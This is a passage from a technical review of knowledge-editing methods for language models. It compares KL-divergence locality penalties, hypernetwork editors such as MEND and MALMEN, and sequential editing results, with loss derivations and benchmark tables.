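The capped target loss works with the target's log-odds, o = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the edited model's probability for a target token. With a threshold of 0.85, the loss is

max(0, ln(0.85/0.15) − o)

This loss is 1.73 + 4.60 = 6.33 at p = 0.01 and zero once p reaches 0.85. Below that threshold, the magnitude of its gradient with respect to the target's logit is always 1. For the standard loss, the magnitude is 1 − p, which falls to 0.2 at p = 0.8 but stays above zero for any p below 1. If the target has several tokens, the cap applies to each token separately.

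The non-target KL covers the other tokens at the same position. It removes the target from both models' distributions, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and computes the KL divergence between the results, again with the original model's first. Suppose, for simplicity, that each name is a single token and that, for the prime minister question, the original model gives "Starmer" a probability of 0.90, "Sunak" 0.05, "Burnham" 0.01 and all other tokens a combined 0.04. Two edited models both give "Burnham" 0.85.

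| Token | Original | Edited, proportions kept | Edited, proportions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham (edit target) | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Starmer | 0.90 | 0.136 | 0.05 |
| Sunak | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| All others | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| Standard edit loss | 4.61 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Full KL (nats) | 0 | 1.82 | 2.55 |
| Non-target KL (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

The standard loss cannot tell the two edited models apart. The full KL can, but it also charges 1.82 nats for the very change the edit is meant to make:

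0.01 × ln(0.01/0.85) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.15) = −0.04 + 1.87 = 1.82

In general, the full KL equals a term for the change in the target's probability plus (1 − p₀) times the non-target KL, where p₀ is the target's original probability. KLOD keeps only the non-target part, since the edit requires the target's probability to change.

A full KL at the target position works against the edit. If an editor added it to the standard loss with a weight of 0.6, the two gradients would cancel once the target's probability reached (1 + 0.6 × 0.01)/1.6, or about 0.63, which is still enough to make "Burnham" the top answer. This fits an ablation by Jeong and colleagues, in which success on the edit inputs stayed above 99% with either the full or the non-target KL. Locality was better with the non-target KL, at 41.30 against 32.90 with the capped loss and 26.77 against 22.55 with the standard loss. They left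 out the prompt KL in all four cases.

The prompt KL covers the positions before the answer. A language model processing "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" predicts a next token after "Who", after "Who is", and so on. None of these predictions has to change, so KLOD applies the full KL to them.

KLOD computes every term in its loss from the text of the edits alone. Other editing methods also train on unedited facts, which someone has to choose.

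### KLOD's results

Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits at a time to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Each run made 25 passes over the edits in batches of 100, or 750 gradient steps, so the missing penalty on the first step hardly matters. Locality is the percentage of top predictions that stayed the same, and general ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

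| Model and edits | Method | Edit inputs | Paraphrases | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |
| | KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |
| Llama 3, zsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.93 | 89.21 | 51.24 | 62.10 |
| | KLOD | 99.89 | 86.85 | 86.47 | 61.42 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.63 | 55.20 | 8.13 | 50.05 |
| | KLOD | 99.60 | 68.10 | 29.45 | 50.48 |
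| Qwen2.5, zsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.92 | 88.56 | 68.72 | 57.27 |
| | KLOD | 99.92 | 87.92 | 78.50 | 56.80 |

Locality improved in all four settings. With CounterFact edits to Llama 3, it rose from 1.87 to 44.75, while success on paraphrases fell from 55.83 to 47.37. KLOD's locality in this setting averaged 46.51 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.98, so chance does not explain the gap. The loss on paraphrases resembles the one in FT+KL, but it did not occur on Qwen2.5, where KLOD outperformed LocFT-BF on both CounterFact paraphrases and locality.

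The threshold sets the balance between paraphrase performance and locality. Raising it from 0.85 to almost 1 on Llama 3 increased the paraphrase score to 62.35 and lowered the locality score to 19.48, both still better than LocFT-BF's. Many edits failed when the threshold was below about 0.4, because a target with less than half the probability may not be the top answer.

The advantage also held in larger runs. After 150,000 zsRE edits, KLOD's locality was around 60, about twice that of LocFT-BF, and the two methods had similar success on edit inputs and paraphrases. KLOD takes roughly twice as long per edit because it computes the original model's probabilities, but still less than a second.

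One of the LocFT-BF figures conflicts with the original paper. Yang and colleagues found that 3,000 CounterFact edits barely changed Llama 3's general ability score, from 57.26 to 57.13. When Jeong and colleagues reran the method with the official code, the score fell from 62.11 to 41.92. The unedited scores differ, so the two teams evidently ran the benchmarks differently, but that alone would not explain a 20-point loss, especially since the rerun showed no loss with zsRE edits. KLOD's benefit for general ability on CounterFact is therefore less certain than its benefit for locality, for which the original paper has no conflicting figure.

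### Why the edit text protects other inputs

Jeong and colleagues removed the KL terms one at a time on Llama 3.

| Terms in the loss | Locality, CounterFact | General ability, CounterFact | Locality, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped target loss only | 2.02 | 44.24 | 50.93 |
| With prompt KL | 9.15 | 60.78 | 82.09 |
| With non-target KL | 41.30 | 60.70 | 81.26 |
| With both | 44.75 | 60.77 | 86.47 |

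The cap by itself contributes almost nothing. Either KL term restores general ability nearly to its original level, but with the prompt KL alone, more than 90% of predictions on CounterFact's locality inputs still change. A model can keep its benchmark scores while losing nearly all of its locality, so a benchmark average may not be an adequate substitute for a locality test.

CounterFact's locality questions concern neighboring facts, so they tend to call for the same kind of answer as the edits. This may be why the non-target KL matters so much more there, since it is the only term that protects predictions at the point where an answer begins. It also helped most with unlikely targets. Adding it to the capped loss raised locality by 45.7 points in the quarter of CounterFact edits whose targets had the lowest original probability, compared with 33.3 points in the quarter with the highest.

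The Fisher matrix may explain how text about 3,000 edited facts can protect facts that the text doesn't mention. A prediction over 50,000 tokens can restrict 49,999 directions, and the non-target KL leaves only one of them free, the one that raises the target relative to all other tokens. Thousands of such positions, together with the prompts, may restrict much of how changing a single matrix in layer 22 can affect the output. CrispEdit's results are consistent with this explanation, since curvature from Wikipedia text helped preserve performance on mathematics. Jeong and colleagues did not test the explanation, but they measured less drift on unrelated prompts with KLOD than with LocFT-BF.

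The cap does improve locality once the KL terms are present. Jeong and colleagues compared KLOD's loss with a standard loss that stops at the same threshold, adjusting the KL weights until both did about equally well on paraphrases. Locality was 44.75 with KLOD's loss and 37.50 with the standard loss. The two losses stop at different points only when a target has several tokens, as 40 of the 3,000 CounterFact targets do. Most of the difference must therefore come from how strongly each loss pushes the model toward the target before the threshold, or from the adjusted KL weights.

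Even with both KL terms, 55% of the predictions on CounterFact's locality inputs changed. In about 12% of all cases, the new prediction was a token from the target of the edit paired with that input, and in the other 43% it was something else. The 43% may include targets that leaked from the other 2,999 edits, because the count of leaked targets includes only those from the paired edit. The tests also cover only facts and general abilities, not refusals. A prompt about a prime minister gives the model little reason to refuse, so neither KL term directly penalizes a change in how it responds to a harmful request.

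### Clipped updates and other constrained fine-tuning

Another way to restrain fine-tuning is to limit how much it raises the target's own probability. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the edited model's probability for each token of the training text by the original model's. Once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, the token's gradient becomes zero. At the paper's preferred setting, ε = 0.6, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 has zero gradient once it passes 0.016. The training text includes both the new answer and a chain of reasoning, written by the original model, that leads up to it.

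Clipping limits the edit without accounting for any other input. The reference for the ratio also changes, because the edited model becomes the baseline for the next edit. The method therefore limits the strength of each edit but not how far the model drifts over a thousand edits.

After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with this stage alone, only 3.3% of the answers the model wrote freely were right. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 1.4% in the same setup, so clipping cannot be the main reason for the failure. This stage preserved general abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning, with an average score of 54.40 against 50.31. Most of EtCon's success comes from a second stage of reinforcement learning, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. That raised the share of right answers to 67.1%, but the general average fell to 50.25.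 Accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 24.2%, from 31.8% before any editing. The second stage also has a KL penalty, but Li and colleagues measure it from the model produced by the first stage. The penalty therefore helps preserve the edits along with everything else in that model, including any damage from the first stage.

Constrained fine-tuning also does poorly on paraphrases in masked diffusion models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several rounds, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, made 500 CounterFact edits to one such model, LLaDA. Constrained fine-tuning succeeded on 99% of the edit inputs but only 28% of the paraphrases. Their adaptation of MEMIT to these models reached 95% and 64%. Both methods left general abilities almost intact. Park and Jo reported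 the best of several constraint strengths, so a badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain the gap.

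## Training a network that writes the edits

A KL penalty applied only during fine-tuning acts over only a few gradient steps and needs other data for every edit. Researchers can also train in advance by making many practice edits, measuring the KL divergence after each one, and training on the result so that later edits do less damage. The earliest of these methods trained the model itself to be easy to edit. KnowledgeEditor and MEND keep the model fixed during this training and instead train a hypernetwork editor, a separate network that turns one correction into a weight change.

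### Making the model itself editable

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, kept ordinary gradient descent as the editor and changed the weights it starts from. Their editor takes gradient steps, at most ten in the image experiments, until the edit target is the most likely answer. Training looks for weights θ from which those steps succeed and do little harm, by minimizing

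base loss(θ) + c_edit × edit loss(θₑ) + c_loc × KL(θ || θₑ)

Here θₑ stands for the weights after a practice edit. The base loss is the model's ordinary training objective. The edit loss is how far the target's log-probability falls below the top answer's, so it is zero once the edit succeeds. The KL term compares the model before and after the edit on ordinary inputs.

Because θₑ depends on θ, training has to differentiate through the edit itself. For a one-step edit, θₑ = θ − α∇l(θ), the chain rule turns the gradient of any loss L at θₑ into

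(I − αH) ∇L(θₑ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the edit loss l. A ten-step edit brings in ten such factors. Training ResNet-18, a small image classifier, this way took about 2.5 times as long as normal training.

On images, the method roughly halved the side effects of an edit. Sinitsin and colleagues edited networks to give single test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, random new labels, and measured how much each edit changed the error rate on the whole test set. The average change was 1.77 percentage points for a normally trained network and 0.86 for an editable one, and their error rates before editing were almost the same (6.30% and 6.31%). Increasing the KL weight tenfold reduced the change to 0.65 points but raised the error rate before editing to 7.19%. Using elastic weight consolidation while editing the normally trained network reduced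 its average change to 1.24 points.

The choice of practice edits also mattered. In another experiment, Sinitsin and colleagues corrected a classifier on natural photographs that such networks usually get wrong. With random target labels in the practice edits, each correction changed the test error by 0.314 points. With targets chosen to resemble realistic corrections, the change fell to 0.146 points. Practicing on 6,500 similarly difficult photographs gave a change of 0.167 points, so realistic targets were enough.

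Memory was the obstacle to using the method on large language models. Mitchell and colleagues, who reimplemented it to compare it with MEND, give several reasons. Training can change the model's answers before anyone has made an edit, so the method needs a copy of the original model to preserve them. It also computes gradients for every layer, even if the edits will change only the last one. GPT-J's 6 billion weights take up 24 gigabytes at four bytes each. Adam, the usual optimizer, requires a gradient and two running averages for each weight, which adds 72 gigabytes. The copy of the original model adds another 24, for a total of 120 gigabytes before counting intermediate results. The larger of the GPUs that Mitchell and colleagues used has 48 gigabytes of memory.

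They could not run the method on models of 2.7 billion weights or more because training it required too many computing resources. On distilGPT-2, though, it outperformed MEND, with an edit success of 0.93 against 0.86, and raised perplexity less than half as much.

### How KnowledgeEditor produces a weight change

De Cao and colleagues built KnowledgeEditor to produce weight changes without training the model it edits, so it avoids these drawbacks.

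1. Join the question, the model's current answer and the new answer into one text, and encode it with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.
2. Compress the result into a single vector, h.
3. For each weight matrix in the model, use five small networks to turn h into four vectors and one number, η.
4. Compute the gradient G of the edit loss for that matrix, and combine it with these outputs:

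ΔW = σ(η) × (A ⊙ G + B)

A and B are each the outer product of two of the vectors, one with an entry for each row and the other with an entry for each column. A rescales the gradient entry by entry, and B adds an offset. The function σ maps η to a gate value between 0 and 1. When this value is near 0, the weight matrix hardly changes.

Building A and B from vectors keeps the editor to a manageable size. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but A and B together require only 3,072 numbers. Even so, the editor for BERT has 54 million weights, about half as many as BERT. The editor for BART, a question-answering model with 139 million weights, has 67 million.

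The gradient indicates which weight changes would make the new answer more likely. Without it, training for fact-checking took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy, and the question-answering editor never exceeded 75% edit success. Yet the trained editor's weight changes were nearly orthogonal to the gradient, with a cosine similarity of about −0.02, compared with 0.45 for fine-tuning. This could mean that the editor learned to turn the gradient toward less damaging directions, but De Cao and colleagues caution that in a space of so many dimensions, cosine similarity may fall to zero even for related changes.

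### Training KnowledgeEditor under a constraint

In KnowledgeEditor's Lagrangian relaxation, the multiplier α controls the penalty for exceeding the KL margin. De Cao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for the editor's weights and 0.1 for α, so α can adjust much faster than the editor.

At each step they estimated the KL divergence from a random sample of other inputs. The fact-checker has only two possible verdicts, so the divergence on each sampled claim is exact. For BART, they used beam search to find likely answers to compare. Beam search builds answers token by token and keeps only the few most likely partial answers at each stage. Most of the answers it misses are unlikely under the original model, so they get little weight in a divergence that puts the original model first. But an edited model can shift probability from one missed answer to another without changing the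 estimate.

During training, the margin shrank from 0.1 to 0.001 nats for fact-checking and from 0.001 to 0.00001 nats for question answering. Each reduction multiplied the margin by 0.8, so either range takes 21 reductions. If the original model assigns a claim a probability of 0.5, a divergence of 0.1 nats allows the edited model's probability to move as far as 0.71, while 0.001 nats allows only 0.52.

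KnowledgeEditor can also be trained on paraphrases. De Cao and colleagues made these by translating each question or claim into German and back, and kept only those for which the unedited model gave the same answer as for the original. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded. The paraphrases used for testing came from the same procedure.

| Practice edits scored on | Fact-checking: edit inputs | Fact-checking: paraphrases | Question answering: edit inputs | Question answering: paraphrases |
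|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit inputs only | 98.80 | 82.69 | 94.65 | 86.50 |
| Edit inputs and paraphrases | 98.50 | 95.25 | 94.12 | 91.20 |

Including paraphrases in training helped edits generalize without reducing locality. The edited models still kept about 98.5% of their other predictions. Most of the verdicts that changed by mistake were on claims that the original fact-checking model had classified with low confidence, where even a small shift in probability can reverse the verdict.

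### The two vectors in MEND's gradient

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) starts from a fact about how gradients form. A layer multiplies its input vector u by a weight matrix W to give z = Wu. The weight in row i and column j affects only z_i, and does so in proportion to u_j. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, the gradient for that weight is therefore δ_i × u_j, and the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product

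G = δu′

For example, if δ = (0.5, −1) and u = (1, 2), the rows of G are (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2). In a large model where δ and u each have length d = 10,000, their 20,000 numbers determine all 100 million entries of G. A text of several tokens gives one such product per token, and G is their sum.

MEND's editor therefore takes u and δ and produces two new vectors of the same lengths. MEND sums their outer products over tokens, multiplies the sum by a learned step size, and subtracts the result from W. Working on the vectors greatly reduces the number of weights the editor needs, as the table shows for a single d × d matrix. The last column assumes d = 10,000 and a bottleneck of width r = 1,000, where the editor compresses its input to r numbers before expanding it.

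| Editor | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights in the editor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map from the full gradient | d² | 2d | 2d³ | 2 trillion |
| The same with a bottleneck | d² | 2d | r(d² + 2d) | 100 billion |
| MEND | 2d | 2d | about 8dr | 80 million |

Mitchell and colleagues also share one editor among all matrices of the same shape, so editing the feed-forward layers of a language model requires only two. The editor has two blocks. Writing x for the normalized u and δ joined end to end, it computes

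h = x + ReLU( s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁x + b) + o₁ )

output = h + ReLU( s₂ ⊙ U₂V₂h + o₂ )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each product UV forms a bottleneck, and the layer-specific scale s and offset o let the shared editor treat layers differently. At the start of training, U₁ and U₂ are zero and the output equals the input, so the editor begins close to a plain gradient step. With a random start, edit success on distilGPT-2 fell from 0.86 to 0.27, and without normalizing the inputs it fell to 0.02.

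### The MEND training loop

Each round of training makes one practice edit and scores it.

1. Draw an edit input with its target, a paraphrase with the same target, and a random locality input.
2. Run the original model on the edit input, store u for each layer to be edited, and compute δ by backpropagation.
3. Pass u and δ through the editor and subtract the resulting change from the weights.
4. Compute the edit loss, −ln q(edit target | paraphrase), where q stands for the edited model's probabilities.
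5. Compute KL(original || edited) on the locality input.
6. Add the two: loss = 0.1 × edit loss + KL.
7. Adjust the editor's weights to reduce this loss, discard the edited model, and start again from the original.

The original model never changes, so u and δ are constants during the editor's training, and MEND doesn't need second derivatives. Mitchell and colleagues could train it in less than a day on a single GPU, even for a model with over 10 billion weights.

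The factor of 0.1 sets how much the edit loss counts relative to divergence on the locality input. Raising the probability of the target on the paraphrase from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the edit loss by 0.59, which offsets an increase in divergence of at most 0.059 nats. Relative to the edit loss, the divergence penalty is a tenth as heavy as the one Mitchell and colleagues used on most models in FT+KL.

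The penalty can influence even the first step of an edit in MEND, unlike in FT+KL, because MEND measures the divergence after the practice edit and uses it to adjust how the editor handles future gradients. Training also uses far more locality inputs than a short fine-tuning run. Mitchell and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 steps in batches of 10, or 5 million draws, many of them repeats.

For small edits, the Fisher matrix F shows what a perfect editor would do. If g is the gradient of the edit loss and d the weight change, the training loss changes by approximately 0.1 g·d + ½ d′Fd. Where F has an inverse, the minimum is at

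d = −0.1 F⁻¹g

Such an editor would shrink the gradient in directions that strongly affect the locality inputs and stretch it in directions that don't. MEND can only approximate this, because it operates on u and δ and never computes F. As in fine-tuning, the KL term does not penalize weight changes in directions that don't affect the locality inputs.

### MEND and KnowledgeEditor on large models

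KnowledgeEditor failed almost completely when Mitchell and colleagues applied it to larger models.

| Model | Edit success, KnowledgeEditor | Edit success, MEND | Perplexity rise, KnowledgeEditor | Perplexity rise, MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.137 | 0.057 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.068 | 0.031 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | 0.03 | 0.88 | | |
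| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 0.04 | 0.89 | | |

The accuracy of the two T5 question-answering models on other questions fell by at most 0.001. MEND also had higher edit success than FT+KL on all four models, though it raised GPT-Neo's perplexity about twice as much as FT+KL did.

Model size alone doesn't explain KnowledgeEditor's failure, because it succeeded on 95% of edits to BERT and 98% of edits to BART but only 25% of edits to distilGPT-2, the smallest model. Edits to distilGPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J required a ten-token continuation of a passage, which contains more information than a verdict or a short answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that KnowledgeEditor has too little capacity for this, since its A and B are single outer products however long the text is, while MEND adds one outer product per token. But this would not explain the failure on T5, whose edits came from the same question-answering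 data as BART's. Mitchell and colleagues also trained KnowledgeEditor with a learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of De Cao and colleagues' rate, so different settings might have narrowed the gap.

### Many edits at once

MEND makes several edits at once by computing a weight change for each and adding them up. On BART, its edit success fell from 0.98 for one edit to 0.67 for 125 simultaneous edits, even though Mitchell and colleagues had trained it separately for each batch size. The edit success of Editable Neural Networks fell further, to 0.11.

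MEND's decline is partly due to the weight of its KL penalty. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) repeated the experiment with its own version of MEND, which gave the KL term the same weight as the edit loss instead of ten times as much.

| Edits at once | Edit success, Editable Neural Networks | Edit success, MEND | Edit success, MEND with lighter penalty | Accuracy lost, MEND | Accuracy lost, MEND with lighter penalty |
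|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | not tested | 0.002 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| 75 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| 125 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.012 | 0.040 |

With the lighter penalty, 91% of edits succeeded in the largest batch, but the model lost more than three times as much accuracy on other questions. Tan and colleagues attribute both differences to the KL weight.

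The other part of the decline comes from adding the changes together. Suppose two edits have input vectors u₁ and u₂ of length 1 with a dot product of 0.8, and should shift the layer's output by d₁ and d₂. If each weight change has the form d_j u_j′, their sum shifts the output for the first input by d₁ + 0.8d₂, so the first input also receives 80% of the shift intended for the second.

MALMEN, the editor that Tan and colleagues developed, keeps MEND's network but replaces the sum. It collects the input vectors in a matrix U and the intended shifts in a matrix D, and looks for the single weight change S that comes closest to producing all of the shifts. It does this by minimizing ‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖², which gives

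S = DU′(UU′ + λI)⁻¹

In the example, a very small λ makes S shift the output for u₁ by almost exactly d₁. MALMEN learns λ, the strength of an L2 penalty on the weight change, during training. With 512 simultaneous edits to GPT-2, the new answers were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 52.2% when Tan and colleagues added the changes together as MEND does. Replacing this addition also improved locality on BERT, raising accuracy on unrelated claims from 72.9% to 89.5%.

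MALMEN also trains in two stages, backpropagating first through the language model and then through the editor, so its memory use grows only slowly with the number of edits. Tan and colleagues used it to make 16,384 edits to GPT-J at once. Training and editing together took about 12 hours, compared with 34 for MEMIT. Because MALMEN trains on such batches, the KL term measures the damage from all the edits combined.

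Some unrelated answers still changed. After edits to T5-XL, the model placed the Spanish Steps in Naples instead of Rome and gave "San York City" as the setting of *Sex and the City*. The second answer is wrong only in its first word. One token with the wrong probability can make an answer wrong, yet may barely raise the average divergence over many tokens.

### The penalty stops when training stops

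Applying a MEND edit takes only steps 2 and 3 of the training loop, so MEND, like KnowledgeEditor, never measures the KL divergence of a new edit. This makes trained editors fast and lets them work without other data at the time of the edit, but it also means the procedure does not adjust when an edit is unusually damaging.

| Method | When it accounts for side effects | What it needs for a new edit | What its protection depends on |
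|---|---|---|---|
| FT+KL | during each edit | the correction and locality inputs | the few inputs drawn during that edit |
| CrispEdit, FisherEdit | before editing | the correction and a stored curvature estimate | whether that estimate still fits the model |
| Editable Neural Networks, KnowledgeEditor, MEND | while training for edits | the correction | how closely the edit resembles the practice edits |

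Training reduces the average divergence over pairs of practice edits and locality inputs. Because divergence is never negative, a low average limits how often it can be large. If the average is 0.01 nats, the divergence can reach 1 nat on at most 1% of pairs. This limit holds only for edits and inputs from the same distribution as those used to compute the average. If either the edit or the input is of a different kind, the divergence can be arbitrarily large.

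MEND's mistakes on closely related questions illustrate the second case. Mitchell and colleagues corrected a T5 model's answer about which company makes the Astra car to "Opel". The edited model still named the right makers of the Mustang and the Wrangler, but it now attributed the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf to Opel. They blame the locality inputs, which were random and so rarely resembled the edit input closely enough to teach the editor to distinguish between related questions.

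De Cao and colleagues trained KnowledgeEditor to make one weight change per correction. They then tried applying it again whenever the first attempt failed, although it had not been trained for repeated use. Success on fact-checking rose from 98.8% to 100%, but the average loss of accuracy rose from 0.10% to 0.59% of the original. Only 1.2% of the edits had failed the first time, so those edits must account for the whole increase. On average, repeating an edit must have reduced the fact-checker's accuracy by about 40% of the original, which would leave it no better than guessing. The KL constraint had applied to single changes and did not prevent this.

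### New kinds of edit

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) shows how much a learned editor depends on its training edits. It aims to make edits carry over to questions that require an extra step of inference. For example, after learning that Keir Starmer is prime minister, a model should be able to say what year the UK prime minister was born. MEND trains only on paraphrases, so nothing in its training rewards this kind of inference.

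PropMEND changes MEND's training loop by computing the initial gradient from a plain statement of the fact instead of a question and answer, and the edit loss on questions whose answers follow from the fact. Liu and colleagues also got better results by editing lower layers than MEND does. They describe no change to the KL term in MEND's loss.

PropMEND was tested on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, using RippleEdits, a dataset of facts and their consequences. On questions whose answers do not appear in the statement of the new fact, accuracy was 9.2% before editing, 8.2% with MEND and 22.4% with PropMEND. MEMIT, the best of the other editors, reached 12.7%.

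PropMEND also appears to improve locality, but the score is hard to interpret. On questions that the edit should not affect, and whose answers again do not appear in the new fact, accuracy rose from 27.7% before the edit to 35.4% after it with PropMEND, but fell to 23.6% with MEND. This rise means that the edited model answers some of these questions differently from the original, which counts against locality even though the changes are improvements on balance.

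To test how far the training carries over, Liu and colleagues built a second dataset around invented people. For example, an edit states that Adam Jacobson was born in the US, and the model must then name the currency of the country where he was born. Accuracy was 64.0% when the test resembled the practice edits, but only 17.7% in the hardest setting, where it did not. PropMEND still outperformed the other editors there. These figures measure whether an edit carries through to related answers, not whether it leaves unrelated answers unchanged. But because the same network controls both, and the KL term trains it on the same practice edits, the protection of unrelated answers may also weaken when edits differ from those seen in training.

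### Long sequences of edits

Every edit in MEND's training starts from the original model, but in sequential editing only the first one does. For later edits, the vectors u and δ come from a model that the editor never trained on. For this reason, Tan and colleagues describe earlier hypernetwork editors as overfitted to the model's present state.

Side effects also add up over successive edits, and training on single edits does not penalize this. The divergence after many small weight changes depends on their sum. If 100 edits each cause a divergence of 0.001 nats and their effects on the outputs are unrelated, the total is about 0.1 nats. If they all push the outputs the same way, the approximation gives 10 nats, because divergence grows with the square of the weight change. An editor that always shifts the weights slightly in one direction would therefore incur almost no penalty in training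 but do serious damage over a long sequence of edits.

Not every trained editor fails here. Sinitsin and colleagues found that their editable image classifiers coped with a series of edits without practicing on any. Language models have fared worse. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, report that hypernetwork editors tend to fail after about 100 edits. (This is not the team behind EtCon.)

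Their own editor, RLEdit, practices on whole sequences. It makes an edit, keeps the edited model, computes the next gradient from it, and continues to the end of the sequence. After each edit it computes the following loss:

edit loss + λ × KL(original || current) + the same two terms for up to ten earlier edits + 0.0001 × ‖weight change‖²

The weight λ is 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the model and dataset, and older edits count for less. RLEdit adds up the losses over the sequence before adjusting the editor. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, with the editor as the agent and the negative loss as its reward. Unlike in most reinforcement learning, the reward is differentiable, so they can train the editor by backpropagation, as with MEND.

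The KL term always compares the current model with the original, not with the model just before the latest edit. Damage from an early edit therefore continues to raise the editor's loss throughout the sequence, and small shifts that accumulate produce a large penalty.

Li and colleagues made 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 in batches of 20. They also tested versions of MEND and MALMEN retrained on the edited model after every third batch. All figures are percentages, measured after the last edit.

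| Editor | Edit inputs | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEND, retrained during editing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MALMEN | 9.87 | 9.00 | 2.11 |
| MALMEN, retrained during editing | 12.23 | 11.08 | 2.43 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.83 | 81.48 | 29.09 |
| RLEdit | 89.42 | 87.32 | 44.78 |

Retraining should have fixed the mismatch between the editor and the current model, but it barely helped, which suggests that accumulated damage is the larger problem. RLEdit's lead over AlphaEdit on unrelated questions is less informative than it looks, because Li and colleagues used one version of zsRE for the hypernetwork editors and another for AlphaEdit. RLEdit's comparison with MEND and MALMEN does not have this flaw.

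Li and colleagues tested RLEdit with individual parts removed. After 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, the score on unrelated questions was 47.61% with the full method, 2.36% without training on sequences, and 44.43% without the terms for earlier edits. Removing the L2 term raised the score slightly, to 48.43%, although they credit that term with preserving general abilities. They did not test the editor without the KL term, so its contribution is unknown.

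The full method performed well over longer sequences, scoring 41.98% on unrelated questions after 20,000 edits. Like MEND, though, RLEdit computes no KL divergence when it applies an edit. The results show that training on sequences can protect a model through thousands of familiar edits, but Li and colleagues took the practice and test edits from the same datasets, all of them about facts, and did not test new kinds of corrections.

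## Choosing the locality inputs

A KL penalty compares the edited model with the original, so it does not need correct answers. Any text that the edit should not affect can serve as a locality input. Most researchers take these inputs from the dataset that supplies their edits or the one used to train their model, and this choice determines which behaviors the penalty covers.

Methods without a KL penalty also use out-of-scope inputs. SERAC (Mitchell et al., 2022) stores edits in a memory instead of changing the model's weights. It trains a classifier to recognize inputs within an edit's scope, using out-of-scope questions as negative examples. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) mixes unedited facts into the training data and trains the model on their answers.

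| Method | Model or task | Out-of-scope inputs |
|---|---|---|
| KnowledgeEditor | fact-checking | other FEVER claims |
| KnowledgeEditor | question answering | other zsRE questions |
| Editable Neural Networks | image classification, translation | images or sentences from the model's training distribution |
| MEND | BERT, fact-checking | other FEVER claims, drawn at random |
| MEND | BART, trained on zsRE | other zsRE questions, drawn at random |
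| MEND | T5, trained on Natural Questions | Natural Questions |
| MEND | distilGPT-2 | Wikitext passages |
| MEND | GPT-Neo and GPT-J | OpenWebText passages |
| SERAC | T5, harder question set | questions that resemble the edit input |
| Fine-tuning with added facts | GPT-J, 10,000 edits at once | 20 random facts per edit |
| Fine-tuning with added facts | GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time | the 15 most similar facts |

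The same choice applies to editing methods that determine in advance what to protect. AlphaEdit uses Wikipedia facts, CrispEdit uses Wikipedia text and FisherEdit uses exam questions, while KLOD uses the text of the edits.

Mitchell and colleagues tried to match MEND's locality inputs to each model's original training data, so they switched from Wikitext (Wikipedia articles) to OpenWebText (a broader collection of web pages) for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, even though the edits still came from Wikitext. Matching the training data makes the penalty a fair estimate of the average damage to similar text, but it gives little weight to inputs that are rare in the training data and important in use. None of these researchers set out to include requests that a model should refuse.

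### Near misses

A near miss is an out-of-scope input that closely resembles the edit input. One example is the question about Mexico's vice president. After a MEND edit about the president, the model that Mitchell and colleagues were testing gave the new president's name for both offices. (Mexico abolished the vice presidency in 1917, so no name could be right.)

The paper attributes this error, like the one with the Opel edit, to locality inputs that were too easy. The editor can preserve the answer "EastEnders" to the question about Dennis Rickman just by distinguishing Mexican politics from British soap operas, which teaches it nothing about the difference between a president and a vice president.

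Random draws rarely produce a better example. De Cao and colleagues' version of zsRE has 244,173 training questions. If 50 of them are near misses for a given edit, about one random draw in 4,900 will find one, and MEND draws only one locality input per practice edit.

Edits change the answers to some near-miss questions but not others. A longer list of MEND examples, on a larger T5 model, includes 13 related questions that the edits should not have affected, and the edited model gave the edit target for three of them. Two are the Ford and Volkswagen errors that followed the Opel edit. The third followed an edit that credited *Thriller* to Michael Jackson. The model still attributed *Dark Side of the Moon* to Pink Floyd and *Bridge over Troubled Water* to Simon & Garfunkel, but it credited AC/DC's *Back in Black* to Jackson. The examples are illustrative, so three in 13 is not an estimate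 of how often MEND fails.

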